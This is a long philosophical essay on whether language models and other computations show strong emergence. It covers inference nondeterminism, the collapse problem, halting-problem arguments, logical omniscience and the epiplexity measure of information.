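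Rounding causes unintended variation. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so they drop some after nearly every operation, and which ones they drop depends on the order of the operations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. When the lab summed a list of eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals.

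Replies to the same prompt can vary because the server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a prompt may get slightly different arithmetic at a busy hour. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning. Another popular explanation is that a graphics chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly wrong for language models. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

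To test this, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from a model with 235 billion parameters, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different replies. After its engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. Most providers skip this step because it is slow. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

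A server's input includes other people's traffic, which looks random to someone typing a prompt. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces the same outputs. Batch sizes are therefore external conditions, like the seed and the Geiger counter readings, and someone who recorded all these conditions could derive the reply that a particular user got.

### What strong emergence would look like

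The argument does not make strongly emergent behaviour incoherent. It shows what follows from a computer's arithmetic, but whether real machines always follow that arithmetic is an empirical question. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) mentions violated physical laws and broken causal closure (physical events without sufficient physical causes) among the things that strong emergence might involve. The encyclopedia entry *Emergence* gives the example of imaginary water that is liquid at room temperature even though its molecules do not attract one another. Physicists who added up what the molecules do would wrongly predict a gas.

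The equivalent in a computer would be working hardware that departs from its own arithmetic. In the XOR network, the output unit must stay off when both inputs are 1, because $h_1 - h_2$ is then 0. Suppose engineers built the same unit into a large language model and found that it fired at a value of 0 whenever, and only when, the model was answering a legal question. Suppose also that every transistor passed its tests and no cosmic ray had caused the error. The unit would then be responding to what the whole network was doing, under a law that is in neither the program nor the physics of transistors.

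Repeating the run could expose such a law. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking model providers' outputs, notes that if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, a checker can rerun the model and compare the numbers. A mismatch would nearly always have an ordinary cause, such as a bug or a faulty chip. Even a match would not quite rule out such a law, because an identical machine in an identical state might break the rules in the same way. This also weakens the 1,000 matching replies as evidence. A better check would record the inputs to every unit and then recompute the units one at a time on other machines, so that the whole network is never assembled there. If sound hardware kept disagreeing with that calculation, and only during legal questions, strong emergence would be a serious hypothesis, but no such case is known.

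### Is running a program really deducing anything?

Other defenders of emergence accept that each step follows from the last but deny that the steps add up to a deduction in the relevant sense. Schmickl (2022) argues this in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, using the Game of Life. He ran a 201-by-201 grid for 5,000 steps from random starting patterns, with between 0% and 100% of cells alive. For starting densities between about 7% and 70%, the great majority of runs ended with roughly 2.9% of cells alive.

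Schmickl then tried to get that figure from Conway's rule without running it. His shortcut ignores patterns and considers only how many living neighbours a cell has. It does quite well for a variant in which a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. In that variant, growth and death balance between two and three living neighbours out of eight, which suggests a density of $2.5/8 \approx 31\%$, and the simulations gave about 27%. For Conway's own rule, the same method is off by an order of magnitude. A more elaborate model required seven quantities that he could not calculate from the rule. He suggests that the final density is strongly emergent, but says he has no proof.

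But his hypothesis is that nobody can predict the density without simulating the system, and that is weak emergence in Bedau's sense. Schmickl himself got the figure of 2.9% by applying Conway's rule 5,000 times to each of more than 3,000 starting grids. He wants people to presume that a phenomenon is strongly emergent until somebody finds a model that predicts it from the small parts. This gets the burden of proof backwards, at least for a system where everyone agrees that the rule produces every cell. His simulations are already a long deduction from the rule, so the failure of one or several shortcuts is poor evidence that deduction is impossible.

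In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) claims that the abilities of neural networks are ontologically emergent, meaning that their emergence concerns what exists and not only what people can work out. But he calls the networks' indeterminism "only apparent" and says that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. He therefore does not dispute the premise that each step is fixed. If he means strong emergence, he has to deny that these steps amount to a derivation of the ability.

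Havlík's best argument concerns a network that recognises cats, although no single unit in it does. The ability is spread across the weights and extends to pictures that were not in the training data. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic each unit performs, but they cannot say why it leads to the behaviour they see. They also cannot work out which units will be active just from knowing that the network recognises cats. Havlík concludes that the two levels, units and behaviour, are "symmetrically irreducible". He compares them with molecules and heat. Physicists had laws of temperature and pressure before they had a theory of what molecules do, and some philosophers still deny that the laws strictly follow from that theory.

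Havlík is right if knowing the behaviour of each unit doesn't include knowing the connections, and the XOR network is enough to prove it. If the same three units keep their thresholds but the output unit receives $h_2 - h_1$ instead of $h_1 - h_2$, it never fires. Nobody could tell from the units alone which of the two networks they belonged to. But the connections and weights are low-level facts too, and anyone who knows them as well can deduce the network's behaviour with a four-row table.

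He is also right that the low level cannot be deduced from the high level. Raising the threshold of $h_1$ from 0.5 to 0.7 changes none of the outputs, so the threshold cannot be deduced from them. But strong emergence concerns whether the high level can be deduced from the low level, and an ability being shared by many networks does not prevent that.

Havlík is wrong that nobody can determine in advance whether a model will recognise the next image as a cat. He writes that there are no algorithmic rules by which to check, but the program and the weights are such rules. If you first run the image through a copy of the network, you know what the original will output, provided the external conditions are the same. Nobody can at present state briefly what makes an image count as a cat for this network, but that real gap in understanding is compatible with deducing every answer the network gives.

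Havlík concludes with the general principle that abilities are emergent when simple parts jointly produce them and no part has them. The XOR network satisfies this principle. The principle establishes that abilities belong to networks and not to single units, but it does not put any ability beyond the unbounded reasoner. Chalmers set aside this broad sense of "emergent" in his 1990 note because it also covers file cabinets and decks of cards. Havlík also suggests that abilities may come to light only when someone trains the network. This points to weak emergence in Bedau's sense, and Havlík cites Bedau in support of it.

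### Consciousness

There may be facts about a computer that are not about its outputs. If a computer were conscious, facts about its experiences would be the most likely example.

According to *Emergence*, deducing a property from physics usually means defining it by its causes and effects, then finding something physical that plays that role. A mousetrap is anything that takes in a live mouse and leaves a dead or captive one, so describing the spring and the bar is enough to show that a device is a mousetrap. The ability to add three-digit numbers is the same sort of property, because it depends only on which outputs follow which inputs. Pain seems different, because defining it as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes people say "ouch" appears to leave out the fact that it hurts.

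Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking consciousness is strongly emergent. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could apparently still not deduce what it is like to see red. There also seems to be no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences. If both are right, the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience, and some further law of nature must connect them.

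Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, accept that nobody could make the deduction but reject the conclusion. *Emergence* compares the mistake to one of Lois Lane's. She cannot see how Clark Kent could be Superman, but they are one man she thinks about in two ways. "Pain" and some description of brain activity could likewise be two ways of thinking about one thing. Lois can also imagine, without contradicting herself, a world in which Superman exists and Clark Kent does not. This suggests that what seems coherent is an uncertain guide to what is possible, and the argument from the world without experience relies heavily on that guide. According to the entry, science probably could never decide between the two views, because the laws of physics are the same on both.

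That is also why a computer's behaviour remains deducible on Chalmers's view. He distinguishes emergent qualities, such as consciousness, from emergent behaviour, for which quantum measurement remains his best candidate. On some interpretations, consciousness makes a quantum system settle into a definite state. If that ever altered a number in a working computer, the result would depart from the machine's arithmetic, and recomputing the units separately could reveal the difference. Otherwise, even if a language model had experiences that the unbounded reasoner could not deduce, every token it produced, including those in any sentence about how it felt, would still follow from the weights, the prompt and the recorded external conditions.

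## Is a deduction possible in principle if nobody in the universe could carry it out?

That depends on what "in principle" means. A clerk would need tens of thousands of years to work out a language model's reply by hand, and it still seems fair to call the reply deducible in principle. It is less clear what to say about a deduction with more steps than the universe has time for. Philosophers who argue about strong emergence use "in principle" in at least three ways:

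- A fact is *entailed* by other facts if it could not be false while they are true. Nobody has to be able to find this out.
- An answer is *computable* if a definite method would reach it after some finite number of steps, however large.
- An answer is *feasible* if somebody or something in the physical universe could carry out the steps.

The board game Go shows the difference between a deduction that is possible in principle and one that somebody could carry out. Under rules that exclude ties and repeated positions, every game ends with a winner, so the rules entail which player would win if neither made a mistake. The answer is computable by search, because the number of possible games is finite. But each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows $3^{361} \approx 10^{172}$ arrangements. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence’s Collapse Problem*,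 cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang. Searching every arrangement is therefore not feasible, although somebody might still find an argument that settles the question without a search.

### The collapse problem

Broad's test for emergence assumes complete knowledge of the parts. Taylor (2022), in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, argues that complete knowledge makes the deduction too easy. For example, sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. Anyone who knows everything about sodium knows this, and can deduce that salt dissolves in water. The same argument works for any property of any whole, so every supposedly emergent property "collapses" into the parts.

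An obvious objection is that this is cheating, because chemists learned of that property of sodium only by examining salt. Fritzman points out that Broad was imagining an ideal reasoner, for whom the source of the knowledge may not matter. One could also ban dispositions, which are properties about what a thing would do in certain conditions. Taylor objects that some versions of the problem don't involve dispositions, and that a ban needs a better reason than rescuing emergence.

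A more promising proposal, from Wilson and the philosopher Umut Baysan, ties each power to a fundamental interaction, such as electromagnetism or gravity. A power of the whole would count as new if it depended on an interaction that physics doesn't already include, even if the parts had the power to produce the whole. Taylor replies that the proposal then relies entirely on the difference between physical and non-physical interactions. That seems right, but it doesn't seem to be a problem. If salt dissolved because of an interaction that existed only in salt, that would be a major discovery, however one described the powers of sodium.

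Taylor's own solution is to call a property emergent if no explanation is available of why parts in that arrangement always produce it. "Sodium forms a soluble compound with chlorine" more or less repeats the fact that salt dissolves without explaining it, so adding it to the premises leaves the property as emergent as before. The drawback is that salt's solubility stopped being emergent once chemists could explain it. Taylor accepts that emergence of this kind need not reveal anything about the structure of reality.

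The collapse problem hardly matters for neural networks, because the ordinary derivation of a model's output treats each weight only as a number, such as 0.5, and needs no premise that already contains the conclusion. An example of such a premise is that a single weight has the property of producing a model that adds correctly when it is joined to seven billion others in the right way.

### Is strong emergence everywhere?

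Fritzman tries to solve the collapse problem by accepting its starting point and working out what it would require. At ordinary pressures, sodium and chlorine form only one stable compound, NaCl. Between 20 and 200 gigapascals (one gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres), researchers predicted several others, including NaCl₃, NaCl₇ and Na₃Cl. They made two of these by squeezing salt with extra sodium or chlorine between diamonds. Complete knowledge of sodium would therefore have to include what it does with chlorine at every pressure and temperature and in the presence of every other substance, including combinations that never occur.

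Estimates of the information in the observable universe range from about $6 \times 10^{80}$ to $10^{123}$ bits. Fritzman argues that complete knowledge of how everything could combine with everything else would exceed this, and that deducing the resulting properties would take longer than the age of the universe. He concludes that the properties are not deducible, because the deductions are physically impossible, and that strong emergence is therefore "ubiquitous".

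The conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody could read every book in a national library, but that doesn't mean the library contains a book that nobody could read. Fritzman himself allows that the deduction may succeed in any particular instance, and one success is enough to show that the property is not emergent. Knowing what happens in every case also doesn't require listing the cases, because a short law can have more consequences than anyone could write down. For example, the formula for the attraction between two ions covers infinitely many distances.

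Fritzman discusses two objections. Bedau suggested to him that the ideal reasoner is only a figure of speech and need not obey physical limits. Fritzman replies that a reasoner free of physical limits would not be physical, so anyone who believes in one has to give up physicalism. Other philosophers suggested that what matters is whether the conclusion follows from the facts, not whether anyone ever draws it. He replies that the relations between facts and conclusions would themselves take up more information than the universe contains.

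The first reply rests on the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that information is physical and that erasing a bit always increases entropy somewhere. This limits how many records the universe can store and erase, but not which facts follow from which. The rules of Go, for example, entail a winner even though no disk could hold a list of all the games. The second reply treats a thought experiment as a belief. Physicists can calculate how a ball would roll on a frictionless slope without believing that one exists.

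Using feasibility as the test for strong emergence also makes the answer depend on how much time is available. Suppose some result takes $10^{121}$ operations to derive. By Fritzman's test it would be strongly emergent now, but not in a universe with the same laws and enough extra time. Strong emergence in Chalmers's sense would require new fundamental laws, but a result that is entailed and merely takes too long to derive requires none. Entailment is therefore the right standard for whether anything new has been added to the world, and feasibility is the right one for what a finite investigator can find out.

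### Unpredictable but ordinary

Wilson rejects failure of deduction as a test altogether. In a passage Fritzman quotes from her 2021 book, she points out that many ordinary physical events are impossible to predict "even given the resources of the entire universe". One reason is the butterfly effect, in which tiny initial differences lead to large differences later.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles every second and drops its whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error in the starting value also doubles every second. If we know the start to within $10^{-30}$, the forecast is worthless after about 100 seconds, because $2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A forecast for a year ahead would need about 9.5 million correct decimal places, far more than any instrument could measure, even though the system follows a single simple law.

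Wilson makes the same point about artificial systems such as the Game of Life. When Broad was writing, he could reasonably take unpredictable behaviour as a sign of something fundamentally new. Since then, scientists have found and built many unpredictable systems that clearly have no new powers. Wilson would instead look for apparent violations of conservation laws. Such violations in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, led physicists to posit the weak nuclear interaction. A similar anomaly that appeared only in complex systems would be evidence of strong emergence.

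According to Fritzman, Taylor has answered that a test based on deduction or explanation fits how scientists and philosophers use the word "emergence", and that one can begin with this shared concept and look into the metaphysics later. This is a fair defence of a definition, but it gives no reason to think that unpredictable things have new powers, which Wilson denies. Fritzman goes further and argues that whatever nobody could deduce is strongly emergent, however ordinary it seems, and that one can still explain it by citing a law that such wholes have such properties. That would make next year's value of the doubling number strongly emergent, and the term would no longer distinguish cases that involve new laws from cases that involve only long decimals.

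A better answer for Chalmers is that the exact starting value, with its infinitely many digits, entails the value a year later. If "deducible" means "entailed", then the doubling number is not strongly emergent, and Wilson's examples count only against tests based on what someone could work out. Wilson also objects to the entailment test itself. A feature with new powers might accompany its physical base in every possible world, in which case the base would entail it even though it was something new. But such a feature would have to show up as a power that the base lacks, and nobody has found one in a working computer.

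### Programs that may never stop

The doubling number is hard to predict because nobody can measure its starting value exactly. Some questions remain hard even when we know the starting state exactly and the rule is simple. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes: $4 = 2+2$, $6 = 3+3$, $8 = 3+5$. A short program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. If there is none, the program will run for ever, but we could never learn this just by watching it. By 2014, mathematicians had checked every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ without finding an exception, but a larger number could still be one.

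The halting problem is to find a general method that takes any program and its input and correctly determines whether the program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no such method. Suppose somebody had written a program H that always gave the right answer. We could use it to build another program, D, which works as follows:

- D receives the text of some program and uses H to determine whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
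- If H's answer is "it halts", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H's answer is "it runs for ever", D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs that D halts, and it halts if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Turing's proof rules out a general method for determining whether programs halt, but it doesn't identify any single program for which nobody could determine this. For any one program and input, either "print *yes*" or "print *no*" is a program that gives the right answer, although we may not know which. Whether a given program halts is always a definite fact, entailed by its text and input, even though no general method can determine it in every case.

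Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat itself forever. Waiting long enough will therefore always show whether it halts. But a machine with only 50 bytes of memory, or 400 bits, has $2^{400} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{120}$ possible states, more than Lloyd's estimate for the number of operations in the history of the universe. So even for a machine this small, whether it halts is computable, but waiting may not be a feasible way to find out.

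### Knowing an answer that nobody could compute

Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, use this gap to argue that strong emergence is plausible. They assume that the universe is a deterministic computer, or a simulation on one, and that it can perform only a finite number of steps in its whole lifespan. It is also closed: apart from random events, no information enters after the beginning. They then propose that a question and its answer together are strongly emergent if they meet six criteria:

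1. Someone can pose the question inside the universe.
2. It has an objective answer that is not random.
3. Nobody can derive the answer inside the universe from the bottom up, by applying the basic rules step by step.
4. Evidence for the answer could exist inside the universe.
5. Knowing the answer could have physical effects.
6. The answer and the evidence are discoverable inside the universe, with no outside help.

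They argue that certain halting questions meet the first five, and call the sixth only plausible.

Their argument for the third criterion is by contradiction. Suppose that every program that halts had a proof that it halts, which a computer could check in at most $N$ steps. A computer could then try every candidate proof short enough to check in $N$ steps and conclude that the program runs for ever if none worked. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any $N$, even one larger than the number of steps in the universe's lifespan, some programs halt but have no proof of this that can be checked within $N$ steps.

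The fourth criterion relies on a theorem from the 2021 paper $\mathrm{MIP}^* = \mathrm{RE}$ by Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues. The theorem concerns interactive proofs, in which someone convinces a sceptic by answering questions. Murialdo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is blind, and Bob, who tells her that two marbles have different colours. Alice holds the marbles behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks Bob which is which. If the marbles looked the same, he would have to guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, Alice can be nearly certain that the colours differ.

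In the theorem, Alice questions several provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles, whose measured properties are correlated in ways that no ordinary shared information could produce. She turns the program she is interested in into a game for them. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it never halts, they will probably lose whatever they do. Her own work takes no longer for a program that halts after a billion years than for one that halts after a second. She can therefore get strong evidence that a program halts without any hope of running it to the end. (She cannot get similar evidence that a program runs for ever.)

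To meet the fifth criterion, Murialdo and colleagues replace Alice with a robot that flaps mechanical wings if the provers win. The robot's behavior then depends partly on whether a certain program halts, which the universe has too few steps to compute. Yet in their picture the universe has to compute each of its states from the one before, so they find it puzzling how it could reach the state in which the robot flaps its wings.

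The puzzle arises only if the provers can win, so they need some source for the answer. In the paper's first version, the provers are aliens with better computers, but then information enters from outside and the universe is not closed. Murialdo and colleagues therefore imagine an ability, "O", that appears in sufficiently complex people or machines and lets them simply know which programs halt, perhaps through a recurring dream. They doubt that anyone has this ability but see no good argument that it is impossible.

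Their own assumptions supply one. Everything in such a universe comes from applying its rules to an earlier state, together with random events. If the rules produced the winning dreams, the universe derived the evidence from the bottom up within its budget, and the third criterion fails. If chance produced them, the provers would lose the next game. Reliable success of any other kind would mean that the universe was not a closed computer. The paper partly accepts this, since it allows that meeting all six criteria might be evidence against the digital picture rather than for strong emergence.

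To make the sixth criterion plausible, the paper describes a man who wonders whether he is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random motion has assembled in space with false memories. He checks the published solution to a mathematical puzzle that is very hard to solve but easy to check. If the solution is correct, a small, short-lived brain probably didn't invent it, so he has some evidence of an outside world. The test is ingenious, but if it works, it does so because other people's computers solved the puzzle, so it is not a precedent for getting answers that nobody has computed.

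Murialdo and colleagues acknowledge that their strong emergence differs from the traditional kind. They replace Laplace's demon, which has infinite capacities, with a finite reasoner, and they concede that earlier states and the rules may still logically entail the states in question. The cases they need are also all programs that halt. An unbounded reasoner could confirm each one by running the program until it halts, so none of them would be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

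### One output, every prompt, and an agent that keeps going

A finished training run is a derivation that a computer has carried out, and so is each output the model has since produced. The weights and outputs are entailed, computable and feasible, so they pass even Fritzman's test. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would use only one part in $10^{94}$ of Lloyd's total for the universe.

Claims about everything a model would do are different. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each a single token, the number of possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

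$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 10^{4699}$$

Suppose someone claims that a model would never reveal a certain password in reply to any prompt on a finite list. If we fix the settings and the maximum length of a reply, the claim is computable, because we could in principle try every prompt. But trying them all is not feasible. At 14 billion operations per token, the figure for a model with 7 billion weights, Lloyd's $10^{120}$ operations would cover every prompt of 23 tokens, about the length of a fairly long sentence, but not every prompt of 24.

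The claim might still have a short proof. If the password is a single token, and the program sets that token's probability to zero before every draw, then the model cannot output it, whatever the prompt. A proof about a single unit can also cover infinitely many inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $0.5x_1 - x_2$ and replaces negative results with zero can never output more than 0.5. One can carry such limits from layer to layer, but in a large network they tend to become too loose to be useful. Proving that a model will never give dangerous advice seems much harder, because nobody has a precise definition of dangerous advice.

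The wording of a claim about an ability can therefore determine whether anyone could check it completely. Testing a model on all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, in one fixed wording, would take roughly $10^{17}$ operations, which a modern AI chip can do in under an hour. But nobody could test it on the same sums in every possible wording of up to 1,000 tokens.

The halting problem doesn't arise in any of these examples. A single pass through a language model always halts because the number of multiplications is fixed in advance, and generating a reply with a maximum length always halts too. But an agent, a program that runs a model repeatedly and lets it take actions and keep notes, may never halt if it has unlimited memory and time. Suppose a user tells such an agent to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and send an email when it finds one. If the agent follows the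 instruction faithfully, predicting whether it will ever send the email requires settling the conjecture.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no single method can determine, for every AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given condition, unless the condition is trivial. They rely on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting to all questions about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. Like Turing's result, this rules out one method for all models but leaves open whether someone could prove that a particular model meets the condition.

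Using only machines that are certain to halt makes the problem easier but does not always remove it. A program that checks one even number for Goldbach's conjecture always halts, but determining whether it would report an exception for some even number means determining whether the conjecture is false. If the length of the input is also limited, a finite number of runs, all of which halt, would answer the question. The answer is then computable, but with inputs of 1,000 tokens nobody could complete all the runs.

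## How can someone who knows the whole program still be surprised by it?

Someone can know a whole program without knowing everything that follows from it, because working out the consequences takes computation, and a finite investigator can do only so much. Turing (1950) made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in reply to Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

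One version of Ada Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated carelessly. He might assume that two voltages in a circuit were equal, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a fallacy he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. He agreed that this assumption is often useful, but said that people who forget it is false come to think there is no value in merely working out consequences.

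Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise comes from the observer's mind and is no credit to the machine. We can accept this, since a program that surprises a finite investigator may not surprise an unbounded reasoner.

He also described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number. Collecting all $10^{16}$ outputs, at two seconds each, would take more than 600 million years. Someone who had the program could get any single output in two seconds, but answering a question about all of them, such as whether the program ever returns the number it was given, might still require running every case.

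### Logical omniscience

Some theories of knowledge make Turing's false assumption as an idealisation. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, a person knows a sentence if it is true in every situation compatible with their information. Someone who hears a hen clucking behind a fence knows that there is a hen, because there is one in every situation that fits the sound. They do not know whether there is also a silent dog. If $p$ entails $q$, then $q$ is true in every situation where $p$ is true, so anyone who knows $p$ also knows $q$, even if the shortest proof fills a thousand pages. The theory therefore implies that people know everything that follows from what they know, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the problem of logical omniscience.

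Standard probability theory has the same feature, since it requires a reasoner to give every logical truth a probability of 1. For someone who knows a model's weights, its program and its settings, the reply to "What is 345 + 467?" follows from what they know, so they should already be certain of it. A test could then teach them nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ is

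$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

If $E$ was certain beforehand, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ are both 1, so $P(H \mid E)$ equals $P(H)$. Benchmarks would then be useless to any developer who had the weights. But developers run benchmarks on their own models and change their minds because of the scores, and it would be odd to call this irrational.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded the modern version of epistemic logic, accepted from the start that a person may know $p$ without seeing that $q$ follows. He later suggested that such a person counts some impossible situations as possible because they have not yet noticed the contradiction. Another approach separates implicit knowledge, which includes every consequence of what a person knows, from explicit knowledge, which also requires the person to be aware of the sentence. This partly fits the case,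 since a developer with the weights implicitly knows all the model's replies. But if awareness just means having thought of the question, the developer can be aware of the question about 345 + 467 and still not know what the model will reply, because they have not done the arithmetic that produces the reply from the weights.

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, propose a different solution: the content of a sentence includes its topic as well as the conditions under which it is true. That may explain why people miss some consequences of what they know, but a calculation can stay on one topic throughout and still take a clerk 44,000 years to finish.

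The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that reasoners need to assign probability 1 only to the logical truths they know to be logical truths. A developer could then give the reply "812" a probability of 0.8 before the test and 1 afterwards. This permits ignorance of consequences, but it does not settle how much someone with a given amount of computation could be expected to foresee. Answering that requires a measure of information that accounts for computation, and neither of the two standard measures does this.

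### Why the standard measures find nothing new

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. Putting the outcome through a deterministic program $f$ cannot raise the entropy, because each input leads to exactly one output, so $H(f(X)) \le H(X)$. If someone knows both the program and the input, the entropy of the output is zero even before anyone runs the program.

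Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string of symbols and needs no probabilities. The complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts. A million digits of the form 010101… have a very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is enough. A deterministic program adds little here too:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. One can always produce $f(x)$ by producing $x$ and then running $f$ on it. The trained parameters of Karpathy's toy model, for example, can have no more complexity than his code, the list of names and the random seed put together, plus $c$. The definition puts no limit on how long the shortest program may run.

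The result looks stranger for AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By both standard measures, the network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm. That is a fair description for the unbounded reasoner, but anyone else would say that AlphaZero had learned a lot about chess.

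### Output that looks like chance

Pseudorandom generators are the clearest example of what the standard measures miss. A generator $G$ stretches a short random seed $s$ into a much longer string. It counts as pseudorandom if no feasible test can tell its output from a truly random string $u$ of the same length. More exactly, for every test $D$ that outputs 1 for "random" or 0 for "not random", the difference

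$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\right|$$

must be negligible. "Feasible" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. An equivalent requirement is that no feasible method can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing.

JAX, a software library for machine learning, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator like this turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code is public. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of a short program. Yet someone without the seed could do no better than treat the output as a million coin tosses. With unlimited time, they could try every seed until one reproduced the part they had already seen. But there are about $10^{77}$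 seeds, so trying them all at a billion billion a second would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because it is far easier than recovering the primes from the product.

The example also has a limit, because an observer without the seed is missing part of the program's input. Someone with both the seed and the code can compute the million bits in a moment, though they look random to everyone else. The harder case for this question is an observer who has the code and all its input but too little time to work out the output.

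### Splitting a description in two

Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that depend on how much computation the observer can do. You could send a friend some data in two parts, a program that predicts the data and then the corrections it needs. A better program is longer but needs fewer corrections. The best program makes the two parts shortest in total.

For example, sending the results of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would take 1,000 bits at one bit per toss. A program for "heads with probability 0.9" might take 50 bits, and encoding the results with it would take about 469 more on average, for a total of 519. The 50 bits describe a pattern in the data, and the 469 describe what remains unpredictable.

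In the formal definition, the program $P$ must run within a time limit $T$, $|P|$ is its length in bits, and $P(X)$ is the probability that it gives to the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ runs within } T}\left(|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right)$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program, $S_T$, the epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure an observer with budget $T$ can extract. The expected length of the corrections, $H_T$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to that observer. If $P$ is a language model, $H_T$ is its loss in bits per token multiplied by the number of tokens.

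Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to feasible methods, the pseudorandom generator's output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The best description available to this observer is a tiny program that treats each of the million bits as a coin toss, followed by the bits themselves. For this observer, a deterministic program has turned 256 bits of unpredictability into about a million.

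They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This is a weak guarantee, because the guaranteed minimum only doubles when the length goes from a thousand bits to a million. The evidence that real data contain large amounts of structure comes from measurement.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They measure the length of a network's description by the training that produced it, because listing every weight would be wasteful for a large network that had learned little.

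Suppose that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the first piece of training data, which takes few bits if the network expected it and many if it did not. Both then train their networks on that piece, so the two copies remain identical, and they go on to the next. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the data alone would have cost with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network:

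$$|P| \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

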